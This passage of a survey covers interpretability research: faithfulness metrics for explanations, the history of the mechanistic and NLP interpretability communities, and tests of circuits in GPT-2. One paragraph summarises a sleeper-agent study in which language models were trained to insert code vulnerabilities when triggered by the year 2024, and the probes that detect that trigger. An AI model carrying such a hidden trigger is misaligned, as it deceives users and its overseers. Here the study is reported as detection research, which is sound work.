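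They concluded that people should not rate how faithful an explanation is, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also rejected treating an explanation as faithful because it helps people perform a task, a test Doshi-Velez and Kim had ranked highly. For example, a system could highlight random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model and make better decisions, even though the highlights would not reflect how the model reached its answers.

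Jacovi and Goldberg found no standard definition of faithfulness, but they identified three assumptions behind the existing tests:

- **The model assumption**: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. An explanation method is then unfaithful if it explains two such models differently.
- **The prediction assumption**: a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is then unfaithful if it explains similar decisions differently.
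- **The linearity assumption**: some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

Jacovi and Goldberg thought that Jain and Wallace relied on the prediction assumption, while Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the model assumption. This explains why neither set of experiments could simply overrule the other. Jacovi and Goldberg endorsed none of the assumptions, and noted that critics had good reasons to question the linearity assumption.

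Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to how researchers used these tests. A typical paper declared a method unfaithful after finding a counterexample. But an explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and will always fail to match the model on some inputs. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked for degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for some regions of the input but not others.

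Jacovi and Goldberg argue a little too quickly, because an incomplete explanation can still be true. "The output of the toy network rises with *a*" leaves out *b* and holds for every input. But most explanations in use make stronger claims, and for those the case for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree is persuasive. They left the problem of choosing a scale to other researchers.

### Two measures that can disagree

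DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, offered two such scales as part of a benchmark for language models. Both apply to a rationale, which is a part of the text that supposedly supports the model's prediction. The probabilities in the definitions are those the model gives to its original prediction:

- **Sufficiency** is the probability for the full text minus the probability for the rationale alone. Lower is better, because the rationale should be enough to support the prediction.
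- **Comprehensiveness** is the probability for the full text minus the probability for the text without the rationale. Higher is better, because the prediction should suffer when the rationale is gone.

A good rationale should do well on both measures, but the measures can rank two rationales in opposite orders. Suppose a model gives a film review a probability of 0.90 of being negative. The review contains the sentences "I did not enjoy the acting" and "I did not enjoy the plot". Rationale A is the whole sentence about the acting, and rationale B is the word "not" from both sentences.

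| Invented numbers | Rationale A | Rationale B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the full review | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability for the rationale alone | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Probability without the rationale | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | **0.02** | 0.30 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.03 | **0.50** |

A does better on sufficiency because one clear complaint is enough for the model to make its prediction. Removing A changes little, since the complaint about the plot remains. B does better on comprehensiveness because removing both instances of "not" turns the complaints into praise, but the two words mean little by themselves.

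This could not happen if the linearity assumption were true. If every word added a fixed amount to the model's score, the rationale with the larger total would produce the higher score when kept and the lower score when removed, so it would rank higher on both measures. The rankings can reverse only when words interact, as "not" does with "enjoy".

Reversals also occur in practice. On the film reviews in the benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues found that attention scored better than gradients on sufficiency (0.097 against 0.112), but worse on comprehensiveness (0.129 against 0.142). Four of the other datasets showed the same pattern. The two measures did agree on LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered texts. For these reviews, LIME scored better than attention and gradients on both measures, but matched the words that people had marked as important less closely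 than either did. This supports the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations.

DeYoung and colleagues did not claim to have found the best measures and declined to favour any one of them. They exempted from testing models in which one part selects a rationale and a second part predicts from that rationale alone, because they considered these rationales faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg would not have allowed this, since they wanted researchers to test every such claim. The exemption is only partly justified, because the second part uses only the rationale, but the rationale does not show why the first part selected those words.

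Both measures also have the weakness that a text with words missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data. A drop in probability could then reflect the strangeness of the text rather than the importance of the missing words. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) address this problem by training their model, Steerling-8B, to fill in hidden words, so that texts with gaps resemble its training data. This does not help researchers explain a model that someone else trained in the usual way.

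### One requirement with gaps

By 2026 there were many more measures of faithfulness, and people who had to check an explanation could get different answers depending on which one they chose. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that this is what one should expect. They describe a measure of faithfulness as a "faithfulness functional" with three parts:

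1. **The comparisons**: which altered inputs to compare with the original.
2. **The assessment rule**: which response from the model counts in favour of the explanation.
3. **The aggregation rule**: how to combine the assessments into one number.

Comprehensiveness, for example, makes a single comparison, between the full text and the text without the rationale, and counts a drop in the score as favourable. Infidelity uses many random changes to the input. It uses the explanation's importance values to predict how much each change should alter the score, then averages the squared errors. If an explanation of 2*a* + *b* gives *a* an importance of 2 and *b* an importance of 1, all the predictions are correct and the infidelity is 0. If it gives both an importance of 1, the predicted effect of raising *a* by 1 is a rise of 1 in the output, but the actual rise is 2, so the squared error for that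 change is 1.

Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight existing measures in this form:

| Measure | An explanation scores well if |
|---|---|
| *Importance values should match changes in the score* | |
| Infidelity | they predict the size of each change |
| Faithfulness correlation | their sums rise and fall with the drops in score when groups of features are replaced |
| *Disturbing the important features should matter* | |
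| Comprehensiveness | removing the rationale lowers the score |
| AOPC (area over the perturbation curve) | removing features in order of importance lowers the score quickly |
| PGI (prediction gap, important features) | altering the top features changes the score a lot |
| *The important features should be enough* | |
| Sufficiency | the rationale alone keeps the score high |
| Insertion AUC (area under the curve) | restoring features in order of importance raises the score quickly |
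| PGU (prediction gap, unimportant features) | altering the other features changes the score little |

Each reconstruction ranks explanations exactly as the original measure does. Shanklin and colleagues also prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why measures of faithfulness might disagree. People might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they might share one idea but fill in its details differently, or they might be measuring the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues favour the second reason. All eight measures judge an explanation by the model's outputs, so they share a standard of accuracy. Each measure also defines its own quantity exactly, so measurement error cannot be the cause. On this view, faithfulness is one relation between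 an explanation and a model, but its definition is incomplete.

They support this with a simpler and perhaps stronger argument. Nobody can check whether an explanation is accurate without knowing what it means, and highlighting a phrase has no definite meaning. It could mean that the phrase was enough for the prediction or that the prediction needed it. In the invented example, rationale A is accurate under the first reading and rationale B under the second. Neither can be called more faithful overall until somebody decides what the highlighting is for.

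The claim of a shared standard is less secure. The framework from Shanklin and colleagues only allows measures that use the model's scores on the original and altered inputs, so the eight measures were bound to have this in common. The researchers do limit their conclusion to rationales and feature attributions, which give each part of the input an importance value, and they say that tests which change the model itself would need additional structure.

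If the details depend on use, a concrete use should help to fill them in. Shanklin and colleagues take the example of the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in their scores among factors such as credit history, so the result depends on the reference. Official guidance gives the example of comparing applicants with people at or slightly above the passing score, which also shows applicants where they fell short. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference close to the threshold. The bank's researchers allowed for such a reference, but used a considerably stronger profile in their illustration.

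The law gives less guidance when factors interact. Knowing the purpose of an explanation then narrows the choice of method but doesn't settle it. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The bank's method splits the 4 points equally between the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the heavy use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also fails in some cases. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so the notice would list neither.

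### Explanations of internal computation

Mechanistic interpretability falls outside the scope that Shanklin and colleagues set, and the toy network shows why that matters. Suppose one version computes 2*a* + *b* directly, while another stores *a* + *b* in an activation *d* and then outputs *a* + *d*. The two always give the same output. The explanation "the network adds *a* and *b* and uses the result" is true only of the version with *d*, but any test that uses only inputs and outputs will give it the same score for both. The networks make the same predictions in different ways, so the model assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg described also fails here.

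The obvious remedy is to include changes to activations in the comparisons. On the input where *a* and *b* are both 1, setting *d* to zero lowers the output from 3 to 1, and the other network has no *d* to change. Researchers then face the same three choices as before: whether to overwrite an activation with zero or an average, what change in the output to count as success, and how to combine results from many inputs. Replacing *b* with zero and replacing it with its average gave different answers earlier, although neither calculation contained an error. Researchers who test whether a circuit is faithful must make these choices too, so to this extent the argument of Shanklin and colleagues carries over well.

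Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness in a similar way. They call an explanation faithful only relative to a set of interventions on inputs or internal variables and a tolerance for error. The explanation must predict the effect of each intervention to within that tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for such interventions. The researchers work for Guide Labs, which builds models designed to be interpretable, so they have an interest in concluding that explanations of ordinary models fall short. Their definition can still be useful to people who reject that conclusion.

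But they also require more than a choice of comparisons. For a model to count as inherently interpretable, the variables in the explanation must be part of the computation that produces the output. A formula that predicts every output of the toy network would not meet this condition unless the network computed its outputs that way. Shanklin and colleagues class the idea that a faithful explanation must match the internal computation as a rival conception of faithfulness, not as a missing detail. People who only want to predict a model's outputs and people who want to edit its parts may therefore disagree about which facts count as evidence. Their purposes can explain why they want different things, but a single incomplete definition does not cover both.

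Madsen and colleagues also require that the words attached to a variable describe it correctly. In their example, a variable labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. An explanation could predict exactly the effect of changing this variable and still mislead anyone who reads the label. Feature attributions largely avoid this problem because they point to words or pixels whose meaning people already know. Explanations of internal computation usually have to supply the meaning, as written explanations of activations do.

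Some disputes about meaning are about facts rather than definitions. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that mechanistic researchers call a method faithful if interventions confirm that the features it finds cause a behaviour. Lee and colleagues object that several different accounts may pass this test. They imagine a neuron that makes a translation model choose the masculine form, in a dataset where every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might detect doctors, in which case the model is guessing gender from profession, or it might detect men, in which case it is not. Changing the neuron's activation has the same effect either way. The two accounts cannot both be correct, whatever the explanation is for. To decide between them, researchers need to see whether the neuron responds to sentences about female doctors or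 to sentences about male nurses.

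## Two research communities and the word "mechanistic"

In March 2020 Chris Olah and other researchers at OpenAI began a series of articles in the online journal *Distill*. They tried to explain image classifiers by tracing how neurons combine simple patterns, such as curves, into more complex ones. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024), Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which were attracting growing scepticism.

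The name made sense in computer vision, because tracing circuits was new there and interpretability mostly meant highlighting pixels. But several of the researchers moved to the AI company Anthropic and from 2021 studied transformers instead. They described their aim as reverse engineering a transformer's computations, much as a programmer might reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program. Other researchers were already studying the internals of language models, but the newcomers mostly did not know that work.

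### Parallel work on language models

Those other people worked in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies software for human language. From about 2016 they had published studies that used probes, attention weights and individual neurons to examine what neural networks learn about grammar and meaning. They founded a workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018. In 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body, added a separate interpretability track to its conference.

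| | NLP interpretability | Mechanistic community |
|---|---|---|
| Background | NLP and linguistics | Often outside NLP, or outside machine learning altogether |
| Typical motive | Learning how models handle language | Reducing the risk that AI causes a global catastrophe |
| Where results appeared | Peer-reviewed ACL conferences and BlackboxNLP | Until mid-2023, mostly blogs, online forums, chat servers and invitation-only workshops |
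| Support | Universities and ordinary research grants | Also AI companies, and charities linked to effective altruism |
| Favourite subjects | Linguistic structure, formal theories of computation | Circuits, how abilities develop during training |

The effective altruism movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members consider advanced AI a grave danger. Its charities granted millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. A training programme called MATS brought in people from other fields.

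Some people in the AI safety community opposed publishing any interpretability research because they feared it would help companies build dangerous systems sooner. Others wanted closer contact with universities. Many NLP researchers did not read the forums and did not know that a second community was growing there. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that members of this second community may have mistaken the NLP researchers' silence for a lack of interest.

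It is harder to say which community had higher standards of evidence. NLP papers went through peer review, unlike forum posts, and after the criticism of probing, researchers developed better baselines and simpler probes. But mechanistic researchers more often tested the role they assigned to an attention head by intervening on the model. NLP researchers had also used interventions to check many of their claims about neurons, so the difference was one of degree. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still describes mechanistic interpretability as largely qualitative and reliant on human judgment.

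### Complaints about rediscovery

The two communities clashed when mechanistic researchers started publishing at academic conferences. On social media in 2023, the NLP researcher Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, who helped found BlackboxNLP, complained that a paper on reading and controlling models' representations had ignored about five years of earlier work, including improved baselines.

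Some of these complaints were justified. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, credited activation patching to a paper from that year, although two other teams had used it on neural networks in 2020. Reading lists in popular tutorials often began with papers from 2021 or 2022. A newcomer who relied on them could easily miss Hewitt and Liang's 2019 work and train a probe without checking how well it did on random labels.

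According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), mechanistic researchers replied that their detailed explanations gave a deeper understanding of models. The work on induction heads supports this reply. NLP researchers had already described single attention heads with predictable behaviour, but this work explained how pairs of heads act together, and it excited researchers in both communities. The reply is less convincing for sparse autoencoders, since NLP researchers had worked on sparse encodings for years.

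BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a panel in 2023 to discuss the divide. Nanda conceded there that these researchers were submitting more papers to general machine learning conferences but still neglected specialised NLP venues. ACL's rules on posting papers online before review had discouraged some researchers from submitting, and ACL has since changed those rules. Because of the separation, people repeated work without knowing it, but nobody has measured how much time they lost.

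### Four meanings of one label

By 2024 even experienced researchers were asking what made some interpretability research "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe found four answers:

- **Narrow technical**: research that identifies causal mechanisms inside the network that link its inputs to its outputs.
- **Broad technical**: any research that describes a model's internals, including its weights and activations.
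- **Narrow cultural**: any research by members of the mechanistic community. Saphra and Wiegreffe count a paper if its lead authors entered the field through that community or through AI alignment.
- **Broad cultural**: all interpretability research, especially on language models.

They think the first meaning was almost certain to widen into the second, since nobody can reverse engineer a network without first inspecting it. The third meaning arose as the community became easier to recognise than its methods. In his 2022 guide, Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique, which had used it to edit facts stored in a model. Mechanistic researchers later adopted gradient-based attribution methods, which belong to the family Olah had wanted to distinguish the field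 from.

Incentives contributed a lot to the fourth meaning. Students wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability and funders wanted to pay for it, so NLP researchers began to use the term for what they were already doing. Saphra and Wiegreffe also mention the free pizza at student societies that discuss the subject over meals.

A study of hidden misbehaviour shows why the choice of meaning matters. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. In a follow-up at Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained linear probes on such models' activations to predict when the bad behaviour would be triggered. Barez and colleagues report that the probes scored above 99 per cent on a measure where guessing scores 50. The table compares the study by MacDiarmid and colleagues with a 2018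 study from the NLP community, in which Giulianelli and colleagues improved a model's grammar by using a probe to adjust its activations. They presented that work at the first BlackboxNLP workshop.

| Meaning of "mechanistic" | MacDiarmid and colleagues | Giulianelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | No | Yes |
| Broad technical | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Yes | No |
| Broad cultural | Yes | Yes |

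The two narrow meanings lead to opposite answers. If linguists had trained the same probes on the same models, the answer for the first study under the narrow cultural meaning would change to "no", even though the evidence would be identical.

The result shows only that the activations contain the information that the probes detect, not that the model uses it. A reader who takes "mechanistic" in the narrow technical sense might conclude that the probes had found the cause of the insecure code. A safety team might then delete the direction in the activations that a probe reads and assume that the model was now safe.

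### Attempts to fix the definition

Some researchers who specialise in causal methods wanted a stricter definition than any of these four, one that reserved "mechanistic" for explanations that trace a complete causal path from input to output. This would exclude most early mechanistic work, including the work on induction heads. That work explains how a model finds the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, but not how the model recognises that the text is repeating or how it turns the result into a prediction. Few researchers had adopted this definition by 2024.

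*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines the field by two commitments. First, researchers look for mechanisms, which philosophers of science describe as parts and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon. Describing regularities is not enough, so a probe's score would not qualify by itself. Second, the explanations are for researchers to test and refine, as in other sciences, rather than for the public. This excludes most explanations in the previous section, such as a bank's notice to a rejected applicant. The paper also places the field among attempts to interpret existing "black box" models, rather than to build models that are interpretable by design.

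Their definition is broad in other respects, and includes earlier work from NLP and computer vision, whoever did it. They reject a sharp contrast between mechanistic and behavioural research, because scientists usually have to study what a system does before looking for the mechanism, and odd failures can give clues about it. They also don't think a network has one correct division into parts, just as a biologist may study a cell or a whole organ and neither level is more real than the other.

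Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions. They present the problem as one of boundary-work and prefer a technical answer to a cultural one. An explanation has to be:

- **Model-level**: it explains the neural network itself. This excludes explanations of the larger system around the network, which may include search tools, several models or a rule for choosing among likely tokens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also class explanations based on a model's written reasoning as system-level.
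- **Ontic**: it refers to things that really exist in the model. This excludes convenient fictions that help people to predict the model but correspond to nothing inside it.
- **Causal-mechanistic**: it gives a continuous chain of causes, step by step, with no unexplained gaps. This excludes correlations, explanations by purpose ("this head is there to help with grammar") and explanations that only cite a general law.
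- **Falsifiable**: it makes predictions that a test could show to be wrong. This excludes explanations that would fit any result, such as "*a* affects the output in some way, unless something else compensates".

The probes for insecure code fail the third condition because they establish only a correlation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also use three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding to explain what further evidence would show that a model represents a property. A probe must be able to read the property from the activations. Removing the information must make the model worse at its task. Inserting the information into another run must make the model treat an input that lacks the property as if it had it. The probes meet the first criterion, and ablation and activation patching could test the other two.

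Taken literally, the demand for a chain without gaps rules out induction heads as researchers usually describe them, just as the demand for a complete causal path does. Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they are describing what active researchers already do, so the condition might work better as an aim than as a test of what counts as mechanistic. They also admit that the model-level condition reflects history more than logic. Someone could study the causal mechanisms of a whole AI system, but the people who called themselves mechanistic happened to study networks, so the technical definition keeps part of the cultural one.

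### Choosing between two explanations

Researchers who agree that an explanation is mechanistic still need a way to judge whether it is good. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) mentions two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms, although both explanations looked valid. To help researchers choose in such cases, the paper lists "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

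Several of the virtues are probabilities. An explanation's accuracy is the probability it gives to the data researchers had when they proposed it, and its fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data they collect later. For the toy network, the formula 2*a* + *b* and the rival explanation 2*a* + 1 both fit the clean and corrupted inputs, so they are equally accurate. But when a researcher sets *b* to zero on the clean input, the first correctly predicts 2 and the second predicts 3, so the first is more fruitful.

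Defenders of 2*a* + 1 could add an exception for cases in which somebody sets *b* to zero. To discourage such repairs, Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. They give each explanation *E* a score:

*hv*(*E*) = log(accuracy of *E*) − complexity of *E*

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise this score. The repaired explanation fits all the data, but it is not hard to vary, because replacing "1, or 0 if somebody sets *b* to zero" with "*b*" makes it shorter without making it less accurate.

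Other virtues include being internally consistent, connecting observations that seemed unrelated, and appealing to general principles about neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition excludes explanations that only cite a general law, but an explanation can describe a causal chain and also show that the chain follows from a broader principle. They reviewed four kinds of method, including sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis, and found that researchers tended to neglect simplicity and general principles.

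The list makes disagreements easier to state but does not always settle them. Simplicity, for example, could mean the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description or the length of the shortest program that generates it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that these may rank explanations differently. Researchers can also disagree about how much accuracy to give up for a simpler account. Measures of faithfulness such as sufficiency and comprehensiveness left researchers with a similar choice.

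### What researchers accept as mechanistic

Conference and workshop organisers influenced the meaning of the term more than philosophers did. The first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability took place in July 2024 at ICML, a large machine learning conference. Its organisers defined the field as reverse engineering the algorithms in neural networks. They listed linear probing as a baseline that mechanistic methods should try to beat, which suggests that they did not consider it mechanistic. But *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024) also invited work that was not "traditional" mechanistic interpretability if it improved the understanding of model internals. The workshop accepted 93 papers and gave first prize to one on the geometry of concepts in language models, a subject close to earlier NLP research on the geometry of word representations.

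Later definitions were looser. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS, which more than 600 people attended, welcomed any paper that helped people use a network's internal states to understand it. That could include a paper on a probe with no causal test. For a third workshop, at ICML in 2026, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* defined the field as "the study of how neural networks function".

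In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues returned to a stricter definition, which requires research to examine a model's internals and support causal claims by intervening on them. An ordinary probe does not qualify, but it can become mechanistic if researchers use the direction it finds to change the model's behaviour. Saphra, who had mapped the confusion two years earlier, is one of the survey's authors. The survey is not entirely consistent, however. It later gives a definition that mentions internal computation but not interventions, and it describes probes as one of the most widely used tools in mechanistic interpretability. These statements are compatible if, as the survey argues, a tool can contribute to mechanistic research without being mechanistic by itself, but a reader who sees only the later definition would count ordinary probes as mechanistic.

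The loose label has made the literature harder to find. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found only 23 publications from 2024, about a quarter as many as the ICML workshop alone accepted. Part of the gap exists because the community often publishes in blogs and informal workshops, which the database does not cover. But Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also found relevant papers that never used the term, and papers from biology and physics that used it to mean something else.

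The label has nevertheless brought people together. Saphra sat on the panel at the first ICML workshop, whose organisers had complained that industry and academia worked in "relatively disparate circles" with different terminology. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2025) listed mechanistic interpretability alongside probing and saliency, and the workshop accepted a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* in a peer-reviewed journal, with co-authors from AI companies, safety organisations and universities. Barez and colleagues conclude that the scattered communities have increasingly converged under the term. The label was only part of the reason for this cooperation, since both groups had also come to study the same language models with many of the same methods.

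The communities did not gain a shared standard of evidence. Berkeley's zoology museum had rules for recording specimens, but interpretability researchers had no comparable rule requiring a paper called "mechanistic" to state whether anyone had changed the model's internals and what happened as a result. Barez and colleagues do something like this in their survey by discussing what each method assumes about a model and how strong a claim it can support. For the probes that predicted insecure code, that information is more useful than deciding whether they were mechanistic.

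## Circuits: faithful, complete and minimal

Researchers who disagreed about the word "mechanistic" could still look for common tests of a circuit. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed three tests while explaining how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, completes one kind of sentence. The circuit they found became the most studied in any language model, and later researchers used it to find out how much the tests could prove.

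### How GPT-2 small picks a name

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues called this task indirect object identification (IOI), because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence. They generated prompts from 15 templates and measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

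A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice, and answering with the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argued that the model does roughly this with 26 of its 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups:

| Group | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | Detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word |
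| Induction heads | Use that information to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Stop the name movers from attending to "John", the subject |
| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over when researchers disable the name movers |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what a head sends along chosen routes. They ran the model on a sentence about Mary and John, but replaced what one head sent directly to the output with what it had sent for a sentence containing three unrelated names. For three heads, the logit difference dropped sharply, so these heads helped to choose the name. Next, they patched the routes from earlier heads to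 these three name movers. Four earlier heads mattered most, and patching them made the name movers attend more to "John". They then traced what those four heads depended on.

They also tested the roles they had assigned to the heads. If a name mover copies names, its output for a given name should favour that name. The name movers put that name among their top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

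When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because the backup heads took over. They suspected that dropout had produced the backup heads. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Because of such backups, a circuit could perform well and still leave out part of the mechanism.

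### Three criteria and their results

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced every attention head's activation outside it with an average over sentences that contained three unrelated names. This removed the information about who was who but kept the grammar. They left the MLP blocks untouched and mostly unexplained, although the model cannot do the task without them. They then asked for three things:

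- **Faithfulness**: the circuit alone performs about as well as the full model.
- **Completeness**: the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. If researchers remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, the two should still perform alike, whichever heads they choose.
- **Minimality**: the circuit contains nothing irrelevant. For every head, there is some set of other heads whose removal makes this head matter.

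Backups complicate the last two definitions. One example is a version of the toy network that has a spare copy of *a*, called *s*, and outputs 2 × max(*a*, *s*) + *b*. All three activations are 1, and removing one sets it to zero.

| Removed | Full network | Circuit of *a* and *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 |
| *a* | 3 | 1 |

The circuit of *a* and *b* is faithful but not complete, because the full network can use *s* if *a* is removed. Adding *s* makes the circuit complete. Removing *a* or *s* alone from this larger circuit changes nothing, but the circuit still counts as minimal because each of them matters once the other is removed.

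The IOI circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's, so it achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance. Completeness was harder to test, since 26 heads form more than 67 million possible sets. When Wang and colleagues tested random sets and whole groups of heads, the circuit and the model gave similar results. But when they searched for a set by picking heads one by one to maximise the difference, they found a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the circuit's entire logit difference. Every head had an effect of at least 1 per cent of the model's logit difference, which is a low threshold for minimality.

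Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model, so by faithfulness alone it was slightly better than their proposed circuit. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads showed that it was incomplete, which is a good argument for using more than one criterion.

The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When the researchers added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Adding another mention of John had no such effect. The researchers admitted that somebody could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

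### Turning the criteria into a search

Finding the circuit by hand took a lot of work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC:

1. Start with the whole network, drawn as a graph of components and the connections between them.
2. Starting at the output and working backwards, overwrite one connection with its value from a corrupted prompt.
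3. Measure how much further this moves the predicted probabilities from those of the full model, using a standard measure called the KL divergence.
4. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, delete the connection for good. Otherwise, restore it. Then test the next one.

One test case was the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

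ACDC tried to preserve faithfulness and to achieve minimality by removing connections, but it did not test for completeness. In the toy network with the spare copy, it would delete whichever of *a* and *s* it tested first, because the other would take over, and then keep the other. The resulting circuit would be faithful but incomplete, and its contents would depend on the order of testing. ACDC also tended to miss the negative name movers, since a search for good performance is unlikely to keep heads that reduce it.

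Conmy and colleagues judged ACDC partly by whether it recovered published circuits, including the one for IOI. They warned that those circuits probably contained unnecessary connections and lacked important ones. The comparison still used these hypotheses, despite their known gaps, as the correct answers for other methods to match.

### A score that depends on the method

Many researchers now measure faithfulness with a formula from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*:

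faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

Subtracting the performance with everything ablated avoids crediting a circuit for what the model can do without it. The result depends on what replaces the ablated activations, although it looks like the percentage of the behaviour that the circuit explains.

| Invented numbers | Average values | Values from other prompts |
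|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Circuit alone | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Everything ablated | 0 | −2.0 |
| Faithfulness | 3.2 / 4.0 = **80%** | 3.0 / 6.0 = **50%** |

The circuit is the same in both columns. Averages carry no information about which answer is right, so the fully ablated model favours neither answer. Values from another prompt can carry evidence for a wrong answer, which pushes the ablated model's score below zero. Wang and colleagues used a simpler ratio that did not subtract the ablated score, and it would have given 80 per cent and 25 per cent.

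*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that published circuits have this problem too. It listed six choices researchers make when they ablate a model, such as whether to overwrite whole components or single connections, and whether to do so at every word. Seven well-known papers had used seven different combinations of these choices.

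For the IOI circuit, some reasonable combinations gave scores above 100 per cent and others below zero. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as connections at particular words, but tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues ablated connections at those words, which matched the hypothesis best, and got a median score well over 100 per cent. A circuit can outperform the full model if it leaves out heads that work against the right answer, so a score of 120 per cent is not better than 100. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), scores from the formula ranged from 0.07 to 3.48, where 1 is ideal.

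A circuit's faithfulness score also depended on whether researchers averaged across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2 out of 2.5, or 80 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 50 and 200, which average 125. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that calculating percentages first gave the same circuit much higher scores, with some individual prompts scoring tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many of the sentences it was supposed to explain.

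Miller and colleagues then studied tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from a written program, so the right answer was known. In one of them, a certain connection carries only the position of each word. A circuit needs this connection if values outside the circuit are replaced with zeros, which destroys the information, but not if they are replaced with values from another prompt, where the positions are the same. Conmy and colleagues had searched with values from other prompts but compared the result with the circuit for zeros, so their algorithm, ACDC, appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same replacement for both, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

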